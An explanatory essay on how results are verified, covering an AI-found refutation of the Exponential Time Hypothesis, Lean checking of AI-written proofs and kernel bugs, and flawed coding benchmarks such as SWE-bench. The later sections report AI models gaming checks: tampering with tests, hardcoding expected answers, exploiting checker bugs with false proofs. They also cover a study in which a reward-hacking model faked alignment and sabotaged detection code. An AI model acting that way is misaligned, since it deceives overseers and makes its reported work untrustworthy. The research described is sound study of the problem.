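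For some exactly defined properties, no procedure can label every instance. The standard example, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, is whether a program eventually halts. Suppose a program H could always answer this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D runs forever if the answer is yes and halts if it is no. Given its own text, D would halt exactly if it did not halt, so H cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute, rather than how they are written, except properties that all programs have or none do. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it sorts all lists correctly. Many individual programs can still be proved to have or lack such a property, and running a program that halts is enough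 to show that it halts.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each clause has at most three items. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps for n variables, and they conjectured that better methods could not bring the base arbitrarily close to 1. By the summer of 2026 the best method took about 1.307^n steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. For 100 variables, that is roughly 4 × 10^11 steps instead of 10^30.

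On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm, found by AI, that refutes the hypothesis. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where the O hides a constant factor. As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the running time eventually falls below 1.307^n, 1.01^n and every other fixed base above 1. OpenAI also released a proof in Lean. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that this proof covers a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Anyone who needs the sharper bound has to rely on the written argument.

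Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods with a small example. The formula has two clauses, "x or y" and "y or z", and five of its eight assignments satisfy both. If the clauses shared no variable, one could count the solutions to each and multiply. The method replaces y in the second clause with a blend, (1 − T)·y + T·z, where T is a number, and the total count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only z, so the formula splits into two independent pieces with 3 and 1 solutions, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The line has slope −2, so going back from T = 1 to T = 0 adds 2 and gives the true count of 5. In large formulas the line becomes a curve, and most of the work is finding values of T where the formula nearly splits and computing enough slopes there.

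P versus NP remains open, since the new running time is still far above any fixed power of n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990, also remains open. It rules out running times of 2^(L^c) for any fixed c below 1, where L is the length of the formula. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) notes that the new algorithms do not achieve such a running time.

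Brunner and colleagues show that many results that relied on the refuted hypothesis still hold, almost unchanged, under the older one. For the travelling salesman problem in the plane, the refuted hypothesis excluded any method whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The older one still excludes exponents such as n^0.49. Researchers also don't yet know whether some method can reduce the exponent by a fixed fraction when clauses may have any length.

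The new algorithms do not improve practical solvers. Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the result could make computing much more efficient in many settings. Impagliazzo expected it to have immediate consequences for almost no one outside the field.

The numbers so far support Impagliazzo. Dias and Lima calculate that if the hidden constant in OpenAI's general bound were only 3, the bound would beat trying every assignment only for formulas with more than about 10^126 variables. By comparison, the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Dias and Lima also traced the actual constants through OpenAI's proof. For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees a gain only if the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

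Anthropic's algorithm has the same problem. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that on general 3-SAT the algorithm overtakes the best earlier methods only beyond 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables. Improvements to the construction brought the estimate down to 2^(8.6 × 10^9), a number with about 2.6 billion digits. Majdoddin also shows that no algorithm built on the same grid pattern can gain below about 2^6000 variables, so better constants won't close the gap.

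## Proof checkers

A SAT solver settles one finite formula at a time. But the Riemann Hypothesis is about infinitely many zeros of a function, and mathematicians prove such statements with arguments that cover every case at once. In a proof assistant, people or AI systems write these arguments in an exact language, and a small program checks each step. Leonardo de Moura started Lean, the proof assistant behind most of the results of 2026, at Microsoft Research in 2013.

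Well before AI wrote any proofs, some had become too long for referees to check. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculations. Referees spent years on the proof but could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to check it by computer. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is much longer. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge published only the Lean code. A referee reading twenty pages every working day would need about fifty years to finish the prose version.

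### Statements, proofs and the kernel

In most programming languages every value has a type, such as "whole number" or "text". In Lean a mathematical statement is also a type, and its values are its proofs. To prove a statement, an author writes a program that produces a value of that type.

One example is the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number m is even if m = k + k for some whole number k, so a proof that m is even consists of k and a proof that m = k + k. A proof of the claim is then a program that takes two such pairs, one for m and one for n, and returns a pair for m + n. If the halves are k and l, the program returns k + l, along with a short rearrangement showing that m + n = (k + l) + (k + l). For 6 and 10, the halves are 3 and 5, and the program returns 8. The program is a few lines long and works for any two even numbers.

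The kernel is the part of Lean that checks that a program has the type its author claims. If the author had written k × l by mistake, the rearrangement would not have the required type and the kernel would reject the proof.

People rarely write these programs in full. They use tactics, commands that build pieces of the program for them. *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* shows that these pieces vary a lot in size. One tactic proves 2 + 2 = 4 with a tiny program and leaves the kernel to do the arithmetic, while others write out long chains of small steps. As with a solver and its log, the kernel checks only the output, so it doesn't matter how a tactic found its piece of the proof.

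Besides its built-in rules, Lean has three standard axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection. The third makes items equal once a construction has grouped them together, such as 1/2 and 2/4, which stand for the same fraction. Authors can add their own axioms, including the theorem they were supposed to prove. They can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and continue with the rest. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including any use of "sorry". Sutherland found only the three standard axioms in the list for the Riemann Hypothesis.

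The label "proved" therefore means that the statement follows from these axioms by Lean's rules. If the kernel rejects a proof, the statement may still be true. No procedure can determine for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists (a limit closely related to the halting problem), so somebody has to find a proof before a machine can label the statement "proved".

### Four questions about a checked proof

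The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends different checks for "honest" proofs, which may contain innocent mistakes, and "malicious" ones, which may exploit faults in the system. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This precaution is sensible whether or not the AI tends to cheat, since nobody can read millions of lines of proof to check whether it did.

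Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, listed four questions to ask about such code. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four for the new proof.

Only people can judge whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. A two-line statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was already in Mathlib, the community's library of formal mathematics. According to it, every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even number. The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which Riemann's conjecture leaves out. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input, so the statement excludes that point.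 Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted these two lines, and Alpöge's library uses them unchanged.

The two lines rest on definitions of the complex numbers, the zeta function and much else. According to Sutherland's log, the file with the five headline statements and the material they depend on has 51,692 entries, while the full proof has 1,468,418.

A further result makes a hidden error in those definitions less worrying. Maier reports that volunteers combined the new proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, which says that for every n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than about 1.781 × n × ln ln n. (For 5,040 itself, the sum is 19,344 and the limit is about 19,237.) Mathematicians have long known that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis, and a reader can understand it without complex numbers. Even if Mathlib's zeta function were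 subtly wrong, the inequality would still hold, and the classical hypothesis would follow from it by the published argument.

A big enough computer can check whether the code compiles. Compiling runs the tactics and sends the resulting proofs to the kernel. Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines and asked the Xena post's author to look at the code. The author's machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Because unknown code can in theory delete files, the author put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before compiling it. The author refused to say anything about the result until the code had compiled.

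All 175,187 files of Alpöge's library compiled without errors. Dozens of people repeated this and obtained the same exported proof.

A familiar name at the end of a huge library is weak evidence that the code proves the intended statement, because earlier code could have given the name a different meaning. A tool called comparator checks for this. The user writes a challenge file that contains the trusted statement with a gap where the proof should be. Comparator then confirms that the submitted theorem is the same statement, that it uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it. The user also has to take precautions, which are listed in a copy of the tool's documentation at Ecosyste.ms. For example, nobody should have compiled the submission on the same machine beforehand, because the submission might have tampered with the challenge file.

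For the Riemann Hypothesis, volunteers wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independently written tool both found that the theorems matched.

Proof checkers can also determine whether the proof is valid, and the community used as many of them as it could. They ran on an exported file of about 62 gigabytes, which contains the proof but none of the code that built it, so a malicious program hidden in the library could not interfere. One independent checker, nanoda, accepted the file in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64 threads.

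Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, could not process the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A checker called lean4lean stopped at its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. On the morning of 22 November, Lean's official kernel had accepted every file separately but was still checking the whole export. No checker had rejected anything. The Lean and Mathlib communities had declared "full confidence" in the proof a day earlier, which seems justified given how many other checks had finished.

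### Correct proofs under the wrong label

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right at first glance but lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean the natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, because a statement doesn't have to be true to be well formed.

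This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove the faulty version, so it would probably only waste time on a search for a proof. But an AI system could prove the negation of the faulty version in one line, and a careless reader might then report that Fermat was wrong.

Other slips make a hard theorem easy to prove. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. One could write it as "for every N there is a p above N such that p and p + 2 are both prime". Suppose someone instead writes "for every N there is a p such that, if p is above N, then p and p + 2 are both prime". The choice p = 0 satisfies this for every N, because 0 is never above N and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A checker would rightly accept the one-line proof, in a file titled "twin prime conjecture". *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that a wrong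 statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all. It also points out that checking a translated statement takes far less work than checking a proof, which is true of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann Hypothesis.

A proof checker saves people less work when the statement itself is long. The Hodge conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry, uses concepts that Mathlib doesn't yet define. In November 2026 a proposed Lean statement of it relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Anyone who wants to know whether a future proof settles the conjecture will have to read those lines or trust somebody who has.

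The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit none of the infinite families on the list. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. It gives Axiom's success in proving the statement as the best evidence that the statement is correct.

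That evidence covers only one kind of mistake. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would be missing a group that exists, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. If a definition were loose enough to let in groups it shouldn't, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, so a successful proof would not rule out the mistake.

#### The OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. About 45% came with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with such code and finds that for around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 problem in commutative algebra, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but weaker result.

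OpenAI had never said that the Lean files covered every main result. The problem arises when readers see that a paper has Lean code and conclude that a machine has checked the paper. For many of the other papers, nobody had worked through all four questions by mid-November, though Xena saw no reason to expect failures.

Even when the Lean theorem is the right one, its proof may use a different argument from the accompanying paper. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with both a written proof and a Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, showed that the two proofs do not correspond. They explain that an AI asked to translate a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The Lean proof would then be valid but would not show that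 the written proof is correct.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two separate proofs. The label "proved" therefore applies to the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to build on the paper's method still has to check the paper.

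Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation in general is harder than the halting problem, because ordinary mathematical prose is ambiguous and a translator has to resolve the ambiguities. Their result rules out a procedure that works for every text, but it doesn't prevent experts from agreeing on what two particular lines mean.

A third way to mislabel a correct proof is to announce that it proves something else. OpenAI said in October that its work included a proof of the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of another of the Millennium Prize problems. When the Lean code came out, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it established only a weak form of existence. Under the official description of the problem, this form counts only if the solver also proves further properties of the theory. If Woit is right, the press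 release is misleading even if every line of the Lean proof is correct.

### Bugs in the kernel

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with AI help, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it.

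The disproof was invalid because it relied on a check that the kernel had skipped on one part of an unusual kind of definition. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file on 28 July to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and reported the bug. The developers had a fix an hour later and released a corrected version of Lean the same day. People who write proofs in the usual way could not have triggered the bug by accident, because Lean's front end performs the missing check before anything reaches the kernel.

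The kernel bug behind the Collatz file was one of several that summer. A week earlier, the developers had fixed another, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists more fixes. Two of the bugs, including the one behind the Collatz file, could also make comparator accept a false proof unless the user added an independent checker. In August Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported another bug that the company's internal models had found, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two false proofs that exploited it. Older versions of GMP, an arithmetic library that Lean uses, also had bugs that could cause Lean to produce wrong results in rare cases.

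Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that very few such bugs turned up in Lean for years, until AI models became very good at finding them. The same happened with other proof assistants. Some people worried that an AI asked for a proof might look for a bug instead. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen an agent do this without being told to.

#### Independent checkers

The usual safeguard is to run a second checker that somebody else has written. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to how the kernel works, considers writing one a realistic project for an amateur. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the reasoning, which is that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. The bugs of 2026 allow a rough test of that claim:

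| Bug in the official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on a kind of definition (July) | Did not have the bug, but a week-old version accepted the Collatz file | Had the same bug |
| Faulty reuse of earlier comparisons (August) | Rejected the false proofs | No result given |
| Faulty test for whether an expression is a statement (August) | Accepted the false proof | Probably not affected |

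If two checkers each missed one false proof in a thousand, independently, both would miss one in a million. The real rate must be higher because, as the table shows, their errors are not independent. The part of lean4lean that handles these definitions was translated from the official kernel's code, so it inherited the July bug. The nanoda checker is a separate program written in another language, but it still accepted one of the false proofs from August, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

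The older nanoda performed the check missing from the official kernel, but it had an unrelated bug. The Collatz file exploited both bugs and so got past both checkers. The nanoda developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. Two checkers with different bugs can fail on the same file if a person or program designs it to exploit both, so users of independent checkers need current versions of all of them.

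Using more checkers makes such a file harder to write. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, runs them on valid and invalid proofs and ranks them primarily by how many invalid proofs they accept. By December it covered 36 checkers. These tests can find bugs but cannot show that none are left.

For that, a checker needs a proof of its own correctness. At the end of July, Breitner asked Claude to build a version of nanoda that would justify each step in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks it could handle a good part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical. By November he had con-leche, which avoids this slowdown because its correctness proof covers all inputs in advance. If set theory is consistent, con-leche cannot accept a proof of a false statement. This also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might itself contain a contradiction. Separate checkers leave that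 worry open because every faithful checker would reproduce the contradiction.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concluded that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug. This is nearly right, but the bugs would also have to let through the same false step, and one would have to be in a checker that has itself been proved correct. The conclusion also depends on the formal statement correctly expressing the theorem.

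It also matters which program displays the verdict. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean's own check marks next to a nonsensical proof, because of a bug outside the kernel in a function that handles text. The check marks are good enough for everyday work by honest authors, but a result that people will rely on deserves a separate check of the exported proof.

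### What is left to trust

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have opposed this way of establishing theorems since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a result by reading it, criticising it and using it in their own work. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies the argument to OpenAI's October papers, which it calls industrial pollution. It identifies three weaknesses in automated proof: specification, regress and utility.

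The evidence on specification supports them. Most of the wrong labels described above arose because a statement, paper or announcement did not match a valid proof.

The regress is the old question of who checks the checker. A proof that con-leche is correct also needs a checker, and its guarantee depends on set theory, which cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. The usual reply is that there is now much less to trust. This reply is strong for the Riemann Hypothesis, where a mathematician has to trust two lines, the Mathlib definitions beneath them, three axioms and a handful of checkers, instead of 17 million lines that nobody has read. Mathematicians already rely on set theory for ordinary proofs, so relying on it here adds almost nothing to what they assume.

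The kernel is smaller than a long proof and also gets more scrutiny. A mistake on page 90,000 of a proof would matter only to people interested in that proof, and probably none of them would read that far. A kernel bug puts every Lean proof in doubt, so many people look for one, and the Collatz file survived for three days. After a repair, anyone can recheck the old proofs with the new version.

The reply is weaker for the classification of finite simple groups. Readers must still trust, among other things, 5,600 lines of definitions that no expert seems to have vetted. The definitions are far shorter than the proof, but that only helps once someone reads them.

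In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says he believes results that Lean has verified but considers this basically an appeal to authority. He would claim to know that they are true only after studying them. By this standard, mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they use, since few have studied the proof of every result they cite. Machine checking at least makes the authority easy to test. A sceptic with about 50 gigabytes of memory and 64 processor threads can download Alpöge's proof and repeat the con-leche run in under four minutes.

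On utility, DeMillo and Lipton argue that large numbers of unread papers use up the attention mathematicians need to tell good work from bad. Checkers can do part of this sorting. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. A kernel would have rejected the wrong sign, provided the code followed the paper's argument. But a checker gives the same label to a deep theorem and a pointless one, so people still have to decide which of the 372 results are worth understanding.

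## Test suites

Few programs come with a proof of correctness, so developers usually rely on a test suite, a set of inputs with a check on what the program does with each one. A program that passes may still fail on other inputs, and the expected results may be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a program that passes "plausible" and reserves "correct" for one that does what people intended across its whole range of use. A test suite is a partial specification because it states what the program should do in only some cases.

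### From three tests to a proof

Here is a short sorting function in Python:

```python
def sort(items):
    return sorted(set(items))
```

A programmer tests a sorting function on three lists. It returns an empty list for an empty list, [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2], and [−5, 7, 10] for [10, −5, 7]. All three tests pass, but the function is wrong because it turns the list into a set, which removes repeated items. Given [2, 1, 2], it returns [1, 2] instead of [1, 2, 2].

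In property-based testing, the test's author writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a program generates inputs to find one that breaks it. For sorting, the rule is that the output should be in ascending order and contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Suppose a sorting function wrongly drops repeated items. If the generator makes lists of ten whole numbers between 1 and 100, about 37% of the lists contain a repeat, so a hundred lists will almost certainly expose the mistake. If it picks evenly from all 64-bit numbers, even a billion lists will almost certainly contain no repeat. The generator therefore has to favour awkward inputs, such as lists with repeats.

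Hypothesis, a Python library for this kind of testing, checks code directly against the rules, so users don't have to write a complete specification first. Its maintainer, Hatfield-Dodds, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that it has about a million users.

Full verification means proving that the rule holds for every list. Nobody can prove the sorting rule for this function, because [2, 1, 2] breaks it. But if whoever writes the rule forgets the requirement to keep the same items, the proof is easy, since the output is always in order. A proof checker would accept the proof even though the function loses data. A function that always returned an empty list would also satisfy the shortened rule.

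One way to avoid leaving something out is to use a simple program as the specification. De Moura (2026) gives an example in *Lean*, a three-line program that applies an operation to every item in a tree. An AI wrote a version that avoids a technical limit on deep trees and proved that both versions always give the same result. The new code and its proof came to 70 lines, but a reader only has to judge the original three lines.

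### The zlib library, first tested and then proved

In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude did this with little human guidance. The Lean version first passed the library's existing test suite. Claude then proved that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and decompressing the result gives back the original, at every compression level. The number of possible inputs below that size has about 2.6 billion digits, so no test suite could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

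Claude had chosen the one-gigabyte limit to make the proof easier, not because of anything about compression. By June, slides from Lean (2026) showed a theorem that replaced the fixed limit with an output size chosen by the caller, and it holds as long as the data fits within that size. Senjak (2018) had already written a compressor for Deflate, the format at the core of zlib, and proved a similar theorem in Coq, that decompression reverses compression. The 2026 work was new in how little of it people did.

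The theorem doesn't cover everything people want from zlib. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. De Moura's evidence that the Lean version behaves like the original library is that it passed the tests, which show agreement only on the inputs tried.

Tests have one advantage over the proof because they run the whole program as it will be used. The proof assumes that Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and files, works properly. In April 2026, kirancodes tested this assumption in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to try to make it crash. The experiment used a Claude agent and a copy of the code without its theorems or documentation, so that the agent wouldn't stop searching because the code was verified.

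After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere. The ZIP archive reader, about which nobody had proved anything, used the file size stated in an archive without checking it. A 156-byte archive with a stated file size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, but it calculated this sum with 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around to zero at 2^64. When n was 2^64 − 1, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and could then write far more data than would fit. The bug affected every Lean program that stores data this way, including programs that had been proved correct.

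### Wrong programs that pass

Most measurements of how often tests mislabel code come from AI coding benchmarks. In an early effort, Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus in 2023 to strengthen HumanEval, a benchmark of short, self-contained functions. A language model generated new inputs, a program varied them, and reference solutions supplied the expected outputs. The expanded benchmark had about 80 times as many tests, which exposed wrong solutions that had passed the original tests.

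SWE-bench, released the same year, uses larger tasks. A model receives the code of an open-source project and a description of a real bug or missing feature, and has to write a patch. Hidden tests check that the patch solves the problem and doesn't break existing features. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

The projects' developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, and many of the tests don't reliably distinguish other good fixes from bad ones. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program has to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text. The official fix converts the password to text first. The test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 AI-written patches passed without the conversion. These patches would fail if the password were a number.

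Auditors look for wrong patches that pass the existing tests by adding more tests. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to tasks whose existing tests it had found too weak. PatchDiff, another 2025 audit, ran all of each project's own tests on patches from three systems, whereas SWE-bench runs only some of them. Yu and colleagues had a model write wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then wrote tests to catch them and ran these on patches from the 30 top-ranked systems. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), Ma, Mikek and colleagues had AI auditors search for inputs on which patches by Claude Opus 4.8 behave differently from the official fix.

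| Audit | Patches that had passed | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost*, weak tasks in SWE-bench Lite | 599 | 28% |
| *UTBoost*, weak tasks in Verified | 584 | 16% |
| PatchDiff, Verified | 877 | 8% |
| Yu and colleagues, Verified | 11,041 | 20% |
| Ma and colleagues, Verified | 425 | 32% |

(Ma and colleagues give their figure as 26.8%, but that is the drop in the share of all 500 tasks, from 85.0% to 58.2%.)

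The highest figure is probably too high as an error rate, because a patch can differ from the official fix and still be acceptable. It is hard to judge which patches are. According to Wu and colleagues, PatchDiff also generated new tests and found that 260 of its 877 patches behaved differently from the official fix. Reviewers examined 77 of these by hand, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

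Yu and colleagues also checked whether their new tests required details of the official fix that a good patch might not share. They found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected or removed them. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests would still reject 15% of the patches, so 15% to 20% seems a reasonable estimate of the error rate for these systems. Of 100 rejected patches that the researchers studied by hand, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

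Some labels were wrong even though the tests were fine, because the scoring program misread the tests' output. Wu and colleagues report that correcting this with UTBoost changed the results for 64 patches in SWE-bench Lite and 79 in SWE-bench Verified.

AI systems cannot yet reliably write test suites that avoid these problems. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) tested whether AI-written suites detect the original bug, reject every wrong patch in a collection and accept every right one. Across 619 tasks, suites from the best configuration detected the bug in 59% but met all three conditions in only 9%. This result depends on imperfect labels, since the official tests determined which patches counted as right.

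### Good programs that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, usually in the tests or in how the tests matched the description. In one task, the tests call a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs, only one of which is in the description.

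This percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that were difficult for o3. But the flawed tasks in the sample alone make up about 16% of all 500 tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed, which now looks too low.

OpenAI also found that models from three companies could recall details of some tasks or their official fixes, which they must have seen in training. It stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In July it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Most have tests that are too strict or descriptions that omit or misstate what the tests require. In 4% to 9%, the main problem is that the tests check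 too little.

The best score on those tasks had risen to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have passed some of the broken ones, whether by guessing the missing requirement, remembering the fix or benefiting from weak tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

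### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A project's maintainers have further requirements for new code, such as a clear style that others can work with. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any other contribution. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The reviewers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

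Maintainers reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had accepted years earlier, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) adjusts for this and concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests. Poor code quality was a common reason, but some patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Unlike human contributors, the models couldn't revise their work after feedback, so better instructions or a second attempt might close much of the gap.

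The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. This sample is too small to show how often tests reject good code, but it suggests that these errors are less common outside the difficult tasks that OpenAI studied.

Human verdicts on patches are not very consistent either. In a study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, and each patch received five independent judgments. All five agreed for only 118 patches.

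### Tests as training rewards

Test results are attractive as a training signal because nobody has to read the code. The model writes a program, a computer runs the tests, and training makes the model more likely to write programs that pass.

Training against a test suite can work even when the tests make mistakes. Suppose a suite accepts every correct program and 20% of incorrect ones. A correct program then receives five times as much reward on average as an incorrect one, so training pushes the model towards correct programs. But if honest attempts at a set of hard tasks pass 40% of the time and the model finds a trick that always passes, training will favour the trick, even if the model rarely used it at first. Researchers call this reward hacking. An error rate measured on ordinary attempts is a poor predictor of it, because training can make a rare kind of error common.

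A program can pass the three sorting tests without sorting anything if it stores the three expected answers and returns each one when the matching list arrives. De Moura says that a C compiler written by Claude agents does something similar, with fixed values in its code to satisfy the test suite. The compiler can also build Linux and several large databases, so most of it must actually compile code.

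Models can overfit to tests without further training, by revising their code until it passes. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which two models revised patches using visible, AI-written tests, and the researchers checked the results against hidden tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revision raised the number of patches that passed the visible tests from 229 to 251, but the number of those that failed the hidden tests also rose, from 50 to 64. Revision therefore produced 8 more patches that passed both sets of tests and 14 more that passed only the visible ones. With GPT-4o, the increases were 9 and 13.

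Several measurements since 2025 have found that leading models sometimes exploit tests deliberately. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong and colleagues changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. A model could pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests, and leading models often did so. The rate varied greatly with the model, its instructions and whether it could see and edit the tests.

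Models can exploit proof checkers in the same way if developers use the checkers' results as rewards. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom de Moura quotes in his slides, warns that reinforcement learning is "just so good at finding these backdoors". A model could regularly earn rewards by exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel that no person would encounter by accident.

#### Misbehaviour that spread beyond the tests

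*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat on tests. The researchers started with a model that had not yet had safety training. They gave it documents or instructions describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to exit the program early with a success code, so that the failing tests never ran.

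The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about other goals, and it cooperated with people who had harmful plans. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent.

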